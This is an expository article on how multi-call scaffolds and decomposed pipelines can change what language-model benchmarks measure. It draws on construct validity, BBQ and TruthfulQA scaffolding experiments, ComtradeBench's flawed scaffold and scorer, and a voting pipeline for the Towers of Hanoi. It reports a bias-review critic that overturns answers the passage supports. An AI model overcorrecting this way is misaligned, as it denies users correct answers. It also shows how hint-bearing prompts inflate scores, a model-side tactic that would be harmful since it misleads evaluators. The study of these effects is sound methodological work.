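# How splitting a benchmark item into several model calls can change what the benchmark measures, and how to detect it

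## What a benchmark score claims and what a decomposed pipeline does to an item

A benchmark is a collection of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare language models and track their improvement. An item is one question or task, together with its context, answer options and scoring rule. The simplest way to run an item is direct prompting, in which the evaluator gives the model the whole item in one call and scores the reply. Many evaluations instead use a scaffold (many sources say "harness"), a program that builds the model's prompts, runs tools, carries memory between calls and assembles the answer. Some scaffolds, called decomposed pipelines, split the work on a single item across several model calls.

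Moving from direct prompting to a pipeline can change what the model has to do, even though the stored items and answer key stay the same. Each call can look sensible in the log while the full sequence answers a different question, or while the software does the part of the work that the benchmark was meant to test. To tell when this has happened, an evaluator needs a clear idea of what the score should measure.

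### Constructs and validity

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a language model's capabilities as constructs, a social science term for theoretical quantities that, unlike a person's height, cannot be measured directly. Researchers infer them from indicators. For example, MATH, FrontierMath and AIME 2024 are all indicators of mathematical reasoning. If they share a construct, models that score well on one should tend to score well on the others, and these scores should correlate less with scores on benchmarks of unrelated abilities. Constructs also include tendencies, such as agreeing with a mistaken user.

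*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks, examining each one's phenomenon (the paper's word for the construct), task, metric and the claim drawn from the results. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer the problems in a short free response, and the metric is an exact match with the key. A pipeline normally changes the task the model is given but not the metric. The link between task and phenomenon is often poorly supported even before this change, as only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence for the construct validity of their benchmark.

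Validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick (1995) wrote about people taking tests. He treated validity as a property of what the scores mean, not of the test, and pointed out that scores depend on who responds and in what context as well as on the items. For a language model, the scaffold is a large part of that context. So evidence that direct prompting on a set of items measures reading comprehension does not establish what a pipeline measures on the same items, and interpreting the pipeline's scores requires new evidence.

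On a rival account, validity is a property of the instrument, such as a causal relation between the construct and the measurement. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) contrasts this with the argument-based account, in which the evaluator must state the intended inference and the conditions under which it holds. The choice between the two matters less for pipelines than one might expect, because if no call exercises a skill, the skill cannot cause the score, and no argument from the score to the skill will succeed.

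Messick named two threats to a test's validity. In construct underrepresentation, the test is too narrow and misses an important part of the construct, which is what the test is meant to measure. In construct-irrelevant variance, the scores also reflect something outside the construct, which can raise or lower them. Heavy reading demands make a test of subject knowledge irrelevantly hard for poor readers. A stray clue in the format, or a reading passage that some candidates already know well, makes a test irrelevantly easy. Messick thought that both threats operate in every assessment, and he called the question of what counts as irrelevant "tricky and contentious". For example, skill in communicating mathematical ideas may contaminate a test of mathematical knowledge, yet it belongs to the broader construct that American mathematics teachers call mathematical power. The same question arises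 when a pipeline breaks a long problem into manageable steps, because breaking up the problem is incidental to a test of factual recall but may be most of what a test of planning is meant to measure.

### Decomposed prompting

The splitting of questions for language models goes back to a time when the models could manage simple steps but stumbled when a single prompt asked for all of them at once. Khot, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposed Prompting*, worked mostly with models of the GPT-3 family and proposed a division of labour that they compared to a software library. A model call, the decomposer, writes a "prompting program". Each step of the program sends a simpler question to a sub-task handler, which may be another prompted model call, a further decomposition, or a symbolic function such as a calculator or a search index. Ordinary code, the controller, carries questions and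 answers between them. In their notation the program for a question Q is the sequence

((f₁, Q₁, A₁), …, (fₖ, Qₖ, Aₖ)),

where fᵢ is the handler for step i, Qᵢ the sub-question it receives, Aᵢ its answer, and Aₖ the final answer to Q.

The paper's introductory example is a task to take the first letter of every word in "Jack Ryan" and put spaces between the letters. The decomposer first generates a question about what the words are, and the handler *split* returns "Jack" and "Ryan". The next question is what the first letter of each word is. The controller repeats this question for every word, and a second handler returns "J" and "R". The last question is what the letters are when joined with spaces, and the handler *merge* returns "J R". The decomposer generates these questions one at a time, given the original question and all earlier answers. When it outputs an end marker, the controller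 returns the last answer.

This decomposition loses nothing, because *split* needs only the string and the handler that finds letters needs only a word and a position. The same article also accidentally shows how a small error can break a decomposition. The text introducing the example gives the task as concatenating the first letter of every word, but its second step extracts the third letter. This is a slip, and the prompt itself has the right step. A pipeline that followed the introductory text would return "c a" for "Jack Ryan", even though every handler worked correctly.

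GPT-3 was poor at finding the letter at a given position, so Khot and colleagues split that step further into two calls. The first spelled the word out with numbered letters, and the second picked the letter from that list. Accuracy stayed close to 100% as the strings grew longer, while chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning in a single call, fell further behind. Later pipelines still use this layout, although the models are long obsolete.

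Decomposed pipelines differ in what each call receives. On CommaQA, a set of multi-step questions about invented facts, Khot and colleagues had the decomposer write sub-questions without the passage and gave the passage to the handlers that answered them. For open-domain questions, which come without a passage, they used a search index to fetch documents for each sub-question, then gave a final call the original question and the retrieved paragraphs.

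### From item to final answer

Whatever the variations, an item passes through the same sequence:

1. The item enters the pipeline with its context, its question and its answer options.
2. The decomposer, which may be a model call or a piece of code, turns the item into sub-questions.
3. Workers answer the sub-questions, usually one call for each.
4. The reducer, the last call, combines the workers' answers into a final answer, which the evaluator scores against the item's key.

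Each model call in the pipeline is a sub-call. When the workers run without access to one another's answers, the pattern is called map-reduce.

A decomposer D splits an item x into sub-questions, D(x) = (s₁, …, sₙ), and a worker W answers each one, aᵢ = W(sᵢ). In the simplest version, a reducer R then produces the final answer from the workers' answers alone, y = R(a₁, …, aₙ), so y depends on x only through the sub-questions. Two items that yield the same sub-questions will get the same final answer, apart from sampling variation, even if their correct answers differ. Many pipelines therefore also give the reducer the item, so that y = R(x, a₁, …, aₙ). The reducer then has all the information in the item, but it may use the workers' answers or ignore them and answer the item by itself.

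Splitting an item into several model calls can remove part of what it tests, as this invented example shows. A passage about a drug trial reports that patients under 65 had headaches, dizziness, nausea and dry mouth, while patients over 65 had headaches, dizziness and dry mouth but no nausea. The item asks which of these side effects was NOT seen in patients over 65: (A) headache, (B) dizziness, (C) nausea or (D) dry mouth. The answer is C. A model given the whole item has to find the right age group in the passage and take account of the "not".

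The decomposer writes two sub-questions: "What side effects does this drug have?" and "Which side effects are common in older people?" "This drug" is unclear in a call that doesn't include the passage, so suppose the software supplies the drug's name. The first worker lists headache, dizziness, nausea and dry mouth. The second uses general knowledge of medicines to list dizziness, dry mouth, constipation and confusion, and a pharmacist could accept both lists as correct.

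| Part of the item | What remains of it in the sub-questions |
|---|---|
| The trial passage | Nothing; the workers answer from general knowledge |
| "Patients over 65" | "Older people", with no link to this drug or this trial |
| "NOT" | Nothing |
| The four options | Nothing |

The result depends on what the reducer receives. If it gets only the two lists, it will probably report their overlap, dizziness and dry mouth, both of which the trial did find in patients over 65. If it also gets the question and options but not the passage, it can rule out those two, but the lists give it no basis for choosing between the remaining options, headache and nausea. If it guesses evenly, it picks C half the time. A set of such items would then score about 50%, twice what blind guessing among four options gives, even though no call had read a trial report. If the reducer gets the passage too, it can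 read the answer there, and the workers' lists are at best unnecessary.

Researchers have seen less contrived versions of this. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested a pipeline that answers each sub-question in an isolated call. The model sometimes wrote sub-questions that the isolated call could not answer without more context, then asked them again with no better result. *Atom of Thoughts for Markov LLM Test-Time Scaling* (2025) describes a problem at a later step, when a pipeline merges its intermediate results. For the question "Are both Cypress and Ajuga genera?", the method starts with one sub-question for each plant. After the merge, the answers no longer settle the original question and only "create an illusion of answering a certain subquestion".

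### When the task has changed

A pipeline produces a changed task when it answers a question other than the item, or when it leaves the model a different kind of work from the one the construct names. Three questions bring this out:

- Does each call have the information it needs?
- Does the model still do the work the construct names?
- Does the final answer respond to the item?

A call can have enough information without the whole item, as the letter example shows, but what counts as enough depends on the item, not on the call's sub-question. In the drug-trial example, each worker had all it needed to answer its sub-question, and checking each answer against its sub-question would reveal no error. But the workers did not have the trial, which the item is about.

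Splitting an item can change the work the model does even when no information is lost. If a benchmark tests long multiplication and a worker passes the numbers to a calculator, the final answer is correct and responds to the item, but the model has done no multiplication. The change is subtler in Khot and colleagues' letter task. The controller repeats the question for each word, so the model no longer has to keep its place in a growing string, which was plausibly much of what made long strings hard. This is harmless if the benchmark is meant to measure whether a model can find a letter in a word, but it removes most of the test if the benchmark is meant to measure whether a model can carry a procedure through a long input. Messick asked for empirical evidence that test-takers engage in the processes a test is supposed to sample, and a benchmark run through a decomposed pipeline needs the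 same evidence.

Some changes to the work improve the measurement. In another experiment, Khot and colleagues took a model's chain-of-thought solutions to GSM8K problems and added a second call that only extracted the answer. The score rose from 36 to 50.6. The usual extraction code looked for a number after the words "answer is", so it marked solutions that ended differently as wrong even when the arithmetic was correct. Producing a set phrase is not part of mathematical ability, so the extra call removed an irrelevant difficulty in Messick's sense. This holds only if the second call does nothing but extract, because an extractor that finished an incomplete calculation would be doing some of the mathematics itself. Bean and colleagues therefore recommend validating any model that parses another model's responses.

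The form of the final answer is a poor guide to whether it responds to the item. The reducer that reported dizziness and dry mouth would have given a fluent answer to a different question from the one in the item. The reducer that guessed between headache and nausea would have returned a well-formed letter, often the correct one. Such a pipeline fails in both of Messick's ways, because its score doesn't measure reading of the passage but does measure general knowledge about medicines. Changing the task can therefore raise a score as easily as lower it. Gringras (2026) similarly writes in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, a study based mainly on safety benchmarks, that a map-reduce pipeline changes "the effective task" by stripping out the answer options during decomposition.

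For tests given to people, AERA's *Standards for Education and Psychological Testing*, a set of briefing slides from the American Educational Research Association, distinguishes accommodations, which keep the intended construct and give comparable scores, from modifications, which change the construct and may not give comparable scores. Reading a mathematics problem aloud to a blind candidate is an accommodation because the test still measures mathematics, but reading the passage aloud in a test of decoding print is a modification because the candidate no longer has to decode print. The same help can be either, so classifying it requires knowing what the test is meant to measure.

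### Claims about a model and claims about a system

A pipeline's score bears most directly on a claim about the system, such as "this system answers questions about trial reports", rather than a claim about the model, such as "this model can read a trial report". The system includes the prompts, code, tools and model, so splitting an item into several calls is legitimate when the claim is about the system. Work done by a search index or a calculator counts, because it is part of what the user gets. Which component did the work matters when the claim is about the model. Both claims require the final answer to respond to the item, because a system that answers the wrong question performs badly on that item.

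Evaluators and developers also split questions for reasons other than accuracy. Radhakrishnan and colleagues wanted written reasoning that reflects how the model reached its answer, so that a person could check it. On 1,200 questions from four benchmarks, their isolated-call pipeline reached 81.8% accuracy, 4.2 percentage points (pp) below the 86.0% for chain of thought. When they planted a mistake in the reasoning, the final answer changed in 33.6% of cases, against 9.6% for chain of thought, which suggests that the answer depended more on the written steps. A developer who has to audit a system might accept lower accuracy for reasoning that is more faithful to how the model reached its answer.

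They also tested prompts in which the user suggested a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by 21.3 percentage points under chain of thought and by 9.2 in the pipeline. The pipeline is more robust because workers answer in separate calls and see the suggestion only if a sub-question repeats it. The smaller drop therefore doesn't show that the model itself became harder to sway. On a benchmark meant to measure resistance to a user's wrong suggestion, the same isolation would remove the suggestion from most of the calls, so they would no longer test that resistance.

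## When the pipeline's own instructions change the answer

A pipeline can add text to an item as well as remove text from it. Every sub-call needs a prompt, so the model reads fixed instructions written by the developer and sub-questions written by the decomposer, neither of which were in the original item. A request to list the relevant facts may be harmless, but other additions make the model more likely to give a particular kind of answer.

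Developers often add a step that tells the model to review its draft, sometimes for a specific fault such as bias. In a critic scaffold, a separate call does the review. Gringras built one in which the same model, given a different system prompt (the standing instructions that precede the user's message), checks the first answer for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or factually incorrect content. The first agent may then revise its answer once. The critic's prompt completely replaces the benchmark's instructions, so the developer decides what the critic looks for.

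The decomposer's additions are harder to spot because they vary from item to item. Gringras notes that for a factual question about AI, a decomposer may generate instructions for both a factually accurate answer and an answer aligned with the user's request, although the item has only one correct option.

A benchmark's instructions can also interfere with the pipeline. In a feasibility test, Gringras put a benchmark's restrictive instructions into the system prompt of the Recursive Language Model, a framework in which the model decides how many sub-calls to make. The instructions suppressed the framework's functions in all ten GPT-5.2 cases, so recording these as pipeline runs would have mislabelled them.

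### The same four calls with different wording

Comparing a pipeline with direct prompting can't isolate the effect of added instructions, because the number of calls and the wording change together. This limitation applies to the main part of Gringras's study, which ran six models on four safety benchmarks with and without scaffolds. A second phase kept the calls fixed and changed the wording, using the same six models on 300 items from BBQ and 300 from TruthfulQA.

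BBQ is a multiple-choice test of social bias with two kinds of passage. In an invented example of the first kind, Robert and Margaret share a hire car that comes back dented, and the question is which of them drives badly. With only that information, the correct option is "not answerable". The second kind of passage adds that Margaret reversed into a post, which makes "Margaret" the correct option. A model therefore loses marks both for filling a gap with a stereotype and for withholding an answer that the passage supports. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite popular misconceptions, with false answers among the options.

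The baseline passed each item to the model without a review chain. The other three conditions made the same four calls and differed only in wording, which was neutral, moderate or strong. The moderate and strong wordings told the model to review for bias on BBQ and for misconceptions on TruthfulQA. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, a blog post about the study, quotes "analyse for biases" and "rigorously reconsider" from the bias wording. The table gives percent accuracy for the baseline and the neutral and strong chains.

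| Model | BBQ, baseline | BBQ, neutral | BBQ, strong | TruthfulQA, baseline | TruthfulQA, neutral | TruthfulQA, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 96.3 | 95.0 | 94.0 | 98.3 | 97.7 | 98.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7 | 94.0 | 89.7 | 93.3 | 92.3 | 97.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 89.3 | 79.7 | 90.7 | 86.3 | 93.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 91.3 | 91.0 | 79.0 | 79.7 | 79.7 | 91.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93.0 | 93.0 | 87.7 | 69.0 | 79.3 | 87.7 |
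| Mistral Large 2 | 88.7 | 89.3 | 66.7 | 83.7 | 79.7 | 90.0 |

Strong bias-review wording lowered BBQ accuracy in all six models, by 2.3 pp (Opus 4.6) to 22.0 pp (Mistral Large 2) relative to the baseline. The neutral chain lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by 3.4 pp and changed the other five models' accuracy by 1.3 pp or less, so making four calls had little effect by itself. Most of the loss under the strong wording came from items whose passage contains the answer, where accuracy fell by 44.0 pp for Mistral, 28.0 pp for DeepSeek and 26.7 pp for GPT-5.2.

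On TruthfulQA, strong misconception-review wording raised accuracy in all six models, by 0.4 to 18.7 pp. The smallest gain, for Opus 4.6, amounts to one item in 300. The extra calls mattered more here than on BBQ. With neutral wording, they raised Llama 4's accuracy by 10.3 pp and lowered GPT-5.2's and Mistral's by about 4 pp each, so comparing the strong wording with the baseline mixes the effect of the calls with the effect of the wording.

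The neutral, moderate and strong chains all use the same number of calls, so the number of calls can't explain differences between their scores. When the strong chain is compared with the neutral one, Llama 4's gain on TruthfulQA shrinks from 18.7 to 8.4 pp, while GPT-5.2's grows from 3.0 to 7.4 pp. All six models still gain on TruthfulQA, by 1.0 to 12.0 pp, and all six still lose on BBQ, by 1.0 to 22.6 pp. The moderate chain's score falls between the neutral and strong scores for every model on TruthfulQA and for all except Opus and Gemini on BBQ.

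The effect of a review step must depend partly on its instructions and how they fit the items, because two models each had nearly equal starting scores on two benchmarks that then moved in opposite directions. Gemini started at 93.7% on BBQ and 93.3% on TruthfulQA, then lost 4.0 pp on BBQ and gained 3.7 pp on TruthfulQA. GPT-5.2 started at 92.7% and 90.7%, then lost 13.0 pp and gained 3.0 pp. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* proposes that reconsideration overturns correct answers where models already do well and catches errors where they do badly, but these results fit that explanation poorly.

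Gringras presents this phase as descriptive. The registered protocol called for fresh items, but all 600 also appear in the main study. The analysis omits the planned statistical tests and includes records with errors or unreadable answers, which the protocol would have excluded. If strong wording made answers harder for the scoring code to read, part of the BBQ loss would be a formatting problem. The estimates also changed with sample size. In the pilots, which had 50 items per condition and shaped the predictions, strong bias wording changed BBQ accuracy by +4.0 pp for Opus and -22.0 pp for GPT-5.2, compared with -2.3 and -13.0 pp in the larger run. The large effects are probably real, but the data don't establish that Opus changed on either benchmark.

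### A critic that looks for bias

The critic scaffold in the main study produced a similar pattern on BBQ. Compared with direct prompting, it lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on questions that the passage settles and raised it from 96.8% to 98.6% on questions that the passage leaves open.

We would expect this result if the critic made models more likely to choose "not answerable". In the hire-car example, a reviewer told to look for bias sees a woman named as the bad driver and objects, even though the passage says that she hit the post. The objection would be useful if the passage didn't say who hit it. A critic that made the model read more carefully should have helped with both kinds of item, but this one caused a 17.0 pp loss on items the passage answers and a 1.8 pp gain on items it doesn't.

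The average over all four benchmarks hides the loss in BBQ accuracy. The critic scaffold raised TruthfulQA from 83.5% to 87.6% and resistance to users' opinions by 2.1 pp. Its pooled effect was -0.8 pp, within the ±2 pp margin that Gringras had set in advance for treating two conditions as equivalent. The scaffold adds both calls and instructions, so its results alone can't show which lowered BBQ accuracy, but the wording experiment makes the instructions the more likely cause.

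An exploratory test on 150 BBQ items compared a two-agent system, in which the second agent checks for bias, with a three-agent system that adds an adjudicator. Accuracy was 80.7% with two agents and 88.7% with three. The bias checker overcorrected 29 answers, and the adjudicator reversed 26 of these changes, all on items whose passage contains the answer. Gringras cautions that these reversals may not explain the higher accuracy. Still, the bias checker overturned answers that the passage supported.

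### Details that the decomposer repeats

In the main study's sycophancy items, a user describes themselves and their views, then asks for an opinion. A model passes if it doesn't simply give the answer the user would like. In the map-reduce pipeline, the user's politics reach a worker only if the decomposer repeats them. Suppose a user who says he is a lifelong conservative asks about the size of government. The decomposer could write "What are the arguments for a smaller government?" or it could write "Why would a conservative prefer a smaller government?", which is already slanted toward the user's side.

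Gringras used text patterns to search the sub-questions for the user's political leaning, values or stated opinions, across 2,483 model-item pairs from five models. The final answer agreed with the user in 74.6% of cases when the sub-questions repeated at least one of these, and in 60.3% when they repeated none. (Answers the code could not read counted as agreement.) Political leaning had the strongest association with agreement. Details such as the user's profession or location showed no clear association once the analysis accounted for political and personal views.

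On these items, the same pipeline lowered Opus 4.6's resistance by 16.8 pp and raised Llama 4's by 18.8 pp. Each model wrote its own sub-questions, and Opus repeated the user's views in them on 50.4% of items, compared with 25.8% for Llama 4. Agreement was higher when the sub-questions included those views, rising from 54.0% to 81.3% for Opus and from 64.2% to 87.6% for Llama 4. Opus included the views more often, which may explain part of the difference between the two models.

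This is still only an association, because the decomposer doesn't choose at random which details to repeat. It may be more likely to mention the user's party when the question is about party politics, and models may also agree with users most on such questions. The reducer also receives the original item, so the user's views could affect the final answer even when the sub-questions omit them. To test for causation, an evaluator could delete the views from the sub-questions and rerun the workers and reducer on the same items.

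### When an instruction reveals what the item tests

TruthfulQA is meant to measure whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. An instruction to check for misconceptions warns the model of the mistake the items are designed to elicit. In Messick's terms, the warning makes the test irrelevantly easy, much as a stray clue in the format would. The higher score may be accurate for a model that has received the warning, but it is weak evidence of how the model answers without it.

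The strongly worded warning also narrowed the gap between the best and worst model on TruthfulQA, from 29.3 pp at baseline to 11.0 pp, and DeepSeek overtook Mistral. Some of this narrowing was inevitable, since Opus started at 98.3% and had almost no room to improve. On BBQ the gap widened from 7.6 to 27.3 pp, so the differences there mostly reflected how easily each model gave up a correct answer on review. Either set of scores would mislead a reader who took it for a ranking of the models' truthfulness or bias.

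Bias-review wording reveals the purpose of the BBQ items just as plainly, yet it lowered the score because BBQ includes items on which excessive caution is wrong. If the benchmark had only passages that leave the question open, the critic's rise from 96.8% to 98.6% would have looked like a small improvement in fairness. Many benchmarks lack items that penalize excessive caution, so an instruction that names the fault being tested can raise their scores without any sign of harm.

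### Better work or a hint

Good prompting is a legitimate part of testing some claims. A developer who builds a misconception check into a product deserves credit for the errors it catches, and an evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do should look for the prompts that produce its best performance. Gringras notes that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing severe risks, already includes scaffolds in tests of dangerous capabilities. Better scaffolds can also improve a system's safety scores. In *AgentBreeder*, Rosser and Foerster (2025) used an evolutionary search over multi-agent scaffolds and reported an average uplift of 79.4% in safety benchmark performance while maintaining or improving capability scores.

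The reply is weaker when the benchmark measures a tendency, such as repeating falsehoods or deferring to a user, because a prompt that warns against the tendency changes the conditions under which it would appear. A higher score also can't distinguish an instruction that helped the model work better from one that gave it a hint, so a search that selects scaffolds by their benchmark scores could keep either kind.

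The strong wording in Gringras's experiment names the fault and presses the model to reconsider, while the neutral wording does neither, so the experiment doesn't show which of these produced the gain on TruthfulQA. To separate them, an evaluator could run the same four-call chain with a review instruction that is as demanding as the strong one but names no fault, such as "Check your answer rigorously for errors and correct any you find." If this instruction produced most of the gain, that would favour the view that reviewing brings out better work. If the gain appeared only when the instruction named misconceptions, the hint would be the better explanation.

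The evaluator should also include items on which the hint suggests the wrong answer. For TruthfulQA, these could be questions whose popular answer is true. A model that is working more carefully should stay accurate on them, while one that has only learned to distrust popular answers would do worse. The critic failed the equivalent check on BBQ.

These experiments used bias, truthfulness and sycophancy items, so they don't show how large the effect would be on capability benchmarks. The same method would work there. For arithmetic problems that test whether a model can ignore irrelevant numbers, the comparison would be between a general instruction, such as "check your work", and one that reveals what is being tested, such as "some of these numbers don't matter".

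## When the pipeline does the work the benchmark is meant to test

A scaffold's code can do part of a task itself, and if the benchmark is meant to test that part, a high score may have little to do with the model. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) describe an extreme case in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*. It concerns ComtradeBench, a capability benchmark that some of them had helped to build. An agent, meaning a model that works through a task over many turns by calling tools, has to collect records from a simulated data service modelled on public trade statistics. The service spreads the records over several pages, repeats some, mixes in rows of totals and sometimes returns an error instead of a page. The agent must fetch every page, retry after errors, remove the duplicates and totals, and submit the clean records with a log of the run.

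In the published version, fixed code did almost all of this. It retried failed requests, moved through the pages, removed duplicates and totals, and submitted the result. The model filled a few slots in a template, such as which query to run. Two frontier models, Kimi and Claude, each averaged 97.5 points out of 100, and a rule-based script with no model scored 96.8. On a task that tests paging, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.3-70B, two unrelated models of very different size, received exactly the same score on every run.

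In the same scaffold, GPT-5 averaged 93.2 and Llama 89.3, both worse than the script, which uses no model. Scores differed mainly on one task, in which the faults get worse as the agent makes progress. Zhang and colleagues attribute an earlier 21-point gap on that task to the scaffold, the use of a single run, and a slow reasoning model that hit the step limit. So even where models' leaderboard scores differed, the differences didn't clearly reflect how well the models collect data.

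The script's score alone would prove little, because ordinary programs can solve many reasonable tests of a model, such as long multiplication. The problem was that ComtradeBench's scaffold already contained such a program and ran it for every model.

### Which decisions the model makes

Zhang and colleagues turn this into a condition that an evaluator can check. Let D_claimed be the set of decisions that the benchmark is supposed to measure, and D_model the set that the scaffold leaves to the model. A score supports a claim about the model's capability only if

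D_claimed ⊆ D_model.

The model must make every decision that the benchmark is supposed to measure. For ComtradeBench, D_claimed contains retrying, paging, removing duplicates, dropping totals and submitting. In the published scaffold, the model made none of these decisions. An evaluator who finds such a mismatch can give those decisions back to the model or report the score as the performance of the whole system.

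The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because a model may have a choice that makes no difference. If A is the model's choice and Y the outcome, the choice must vary, Var(A) > 0, and at least two options must lead to different expected outcomes, E[Y | A = a₁] ≠ E[Y | A = a₂]. Zhang and colleagues ran into this problem when they built scaffolds with three levels of model control:

- **L0:** fixed code makes every important decision, as in the published benchmark.
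- **L1:** code handles the paging and writes the final file, and the model decides only whether to retry or skip a page after an error.
- **L2:** the model makes all the decisions and writes out the cleaned records itself.

Retries carry no penalty in L1, so three models never chose to skip in 120 episodes, although L1 appears to be a clean test of that one decision. All three retrieved about 83% of the records, and they could not retrieve the remaining 17% because of how the simulated service handled duplicates. Running more episodes would not have helped, since no model ever skipped.

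A follow-up put a quota on requests, so each retry counted against a limit. Partway through half the episodes, faults became more frequent and the quota shrank. The models now skipped 38 times in 120 episodes, and they retrieved 4.6 to 8.7 pp fewer of the records in these harder episodes than in the steady ones. Most of that drop came from having fewer requests, not from a weakness of language models under mounting pressure. A fixed rule that always retries, with no model involved, lost 9.6 pp, and another simple rule based on the remaining quota lost exactly as much as GPT-5.

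### Why one repair was not enough

ComtradeBench also had a faulty scorer. Its rubric gave points for features such as completeness, efficiency and a tidy log, but never compared the submitted records with the correct ones. Under "correctness", it checked whether the number of records matched the number the agent reported. A set of invented records with a consistent description scored 0.987 out of 1, the same as the correct set, and an empty submission scored 0.648.

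Zhang and colleagues replaced the rubric with an F₁ score computed against the true records. If P is the share of submitted records that are correct and R is the share of true records that the agent submitted, then F₁ = 2PR/(P + R). The score is 1 for a perfect submission and 0 for one with no correct records. To separate the scaffold's effect from the scorer's, they ran seven models on a task with duplicated records, five times at L0 and five at L2, and scored every run with both the rubric and F₁.

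| Scaffold and model | Score against true records | Rubric score |
|---|---|---|
| L0, each of the seven models | 1.000 | 0.987 |
| L2, Claude Fable 5 | 1.000 | 0.902 |
| L2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.948 |
| L2, GPT-5 | 1.000 | 0.768 |
| L2, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.000 | 0.781 |
| L2, GPT-4o | 0.400 | 0.614 |
| L2, GPT-4o mini | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| L2, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.000 | 0.523 |

At L0, all seven models submitted identical files, so no scorer could have distinguished the models. The better scorer gives every model 1.000, which accurately measures the fixed code.

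Changing only the scaffold lets the models behave differently from one another, but the rubric scores don't reflect those differences accurately. Llama scores 0.523 even though its submissions contain no correct records. GPT-5 scores 0.768 and Sonnet 0.948, although both submitted exactly the right records, because the rubric graded how they described their work. When scored against the true records, the four strongest models tie again at L2, this time because they all solved the task.

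In a larger experiment at L2, with eight models, five tasks and ten runs of each, averages ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to 0.000 for Llama and Qwen. These results come from one synthetic benchmark. The same researchers also compared the scaffolds that ship with τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, but didn't hand individual decisions over to the model there.

### Zeros that came from copying

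Llama could collect data even though it scored zeros at L2. At L1 it fetched about 83% of the records, like the other models. At L2 it still fetched rows but then submitted an empty file, because it now had to write out every cleaned record again in its final tool call. Zhang and colleagues call this a failure of "marshaling", or packing up the results, and say that it doesn't reflect the quality of the model's decisions.

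This chore can heavily distort scores, as a task with 750 records shows. Each record takes about 54 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), so a full submission needs about 40,000. The experiment allowed 6,000 tokens of output, or 12,000 for reasoning models, enough for 111 or 222 records. Even a flawless agent could therefore score an F₁ of at most 0.26 or 0.46. The six models that attempted the task averaged between 0.000 and 0.127, and the researchers left it out of the overall results. They suggest letting agents submit in parts, or submit only the records' identifiers.

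GPT-4o's score on the duplicates task has a different explanation. In 30 further runs, it always began by requesting page 0 from a service that numbers its pages from 1. The service rejected the request with an error message that included "retry: true", the flag for a temporary fault. In 14 runs, GPT-4o then tried page 1, obtained the records and solved the task perfectly. In the other 16, it repeated the same request until it stopped trying and never obtained the records. The task was designed to test only how models handle duplicates, but it ended up measuring whether GPT-4o recovers from a misleading error message.

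Handing every decision back to the model satisfied the condition but added demands that have little to do with what the benchmark is meant to test. In Messick's terms, L2 removed construct-irrelevant easiness but introduced construct-irrelevant difficulty for some models.

### A million moves of the Towers of Hanoi

A pipeline can also call the model at every step and still leave it much less to do. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a stack of D disks sits on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^D − 1 moves, which is 63 for six disks, 1,023 for ten and 1,048,575 for twenty.

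*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., 2025) tested the reasoning models of the time on the puzzle. According to *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo et al., 2025), the models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but beyond that their success rate fell to zero. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) reports that giving them the solution strategy helped little, and mentions a rejoinder in which the same models wrote a program that solves the puzzle. The models seem to have known a method but failed to carry it out over many moves.

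Some arithmetic shows why long solutions are so fragile. If a model gets each move right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets n moves right with probability pⁿ. At 99.9% per move, the chance of completing ten disks is

0.999^1023 ≈ 0.36.

For twenty disks, the same accuracy gives a chance of about 10⁻⁴⁵⁶.

Meyerson and colleagues solved the twenty-disk puzzle without an error by breaking it into single moves. Each call produces one move and the resulting position. Several calls attempt the same move, and the software accepts the first answer to get k votes ahead of every other. Before counting votes, the software discards replies that are too long or badly formatted, because these more often contain mistakes.

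The effect of voting is easiest to work out for two candidate moves, a correct one with probability p and a wrong one with probability 1 − p. Take any sequence of votes in which the correct move wins, and swap every vote. The result is a sequence in which the wrong move wins. The winner always has exactly k more votes than the loser, so each swapped sequence is less likely than the original by the factor ((1 − p)/p)^k. The odds of a wrong decision are therefore ((1 − p)/p)^k to 1, and the probability of a correct one is

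1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the odds of a wrong move are (1/999)³, or about one in a billion. The pipeline therefore has about a 99.9% chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves without an error. It needs at least three calls per move, or more than 3.1 million in all. With k = 3, Meyerson and colleagues got every move right using gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't produce long reasoning before it answers.

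The calculation assumes independent errors, and the errors were close enough to independent. In two runs over 10,000 sampled moves, the model got no move wrong both times. But one move in the full puzzle took 18 votes, because the model kept reading a list of disks from the wrong end and mistook the bottom disk for the top one. Discarding long and malformed replies reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

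### What was left for each call to do

Each call had only a small job. Its prompt contained the rules, a worked example with three disks, the previous move, the current position of all the disks and a complete strategy. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move had not moved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that left it in place.

In one of the sample replies, the previous move was of disk 2, so the model finds disk 1 on peg 0, moves it to peg 1 and writes down the new position. This step doesn't require knowing why the move helps, how many moves remain or what the final arrangement should look like.

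| Work | One call writes the whole solution | One call per move |
|---|---|---|
| Find a strategy | Model, unless the prompt gives one | Prompt |
| Divide the task into moves | Model | Software |
| Keep track of the position between moves | Model | Software |
| Choose the next move | Model | Model, following the two rules |
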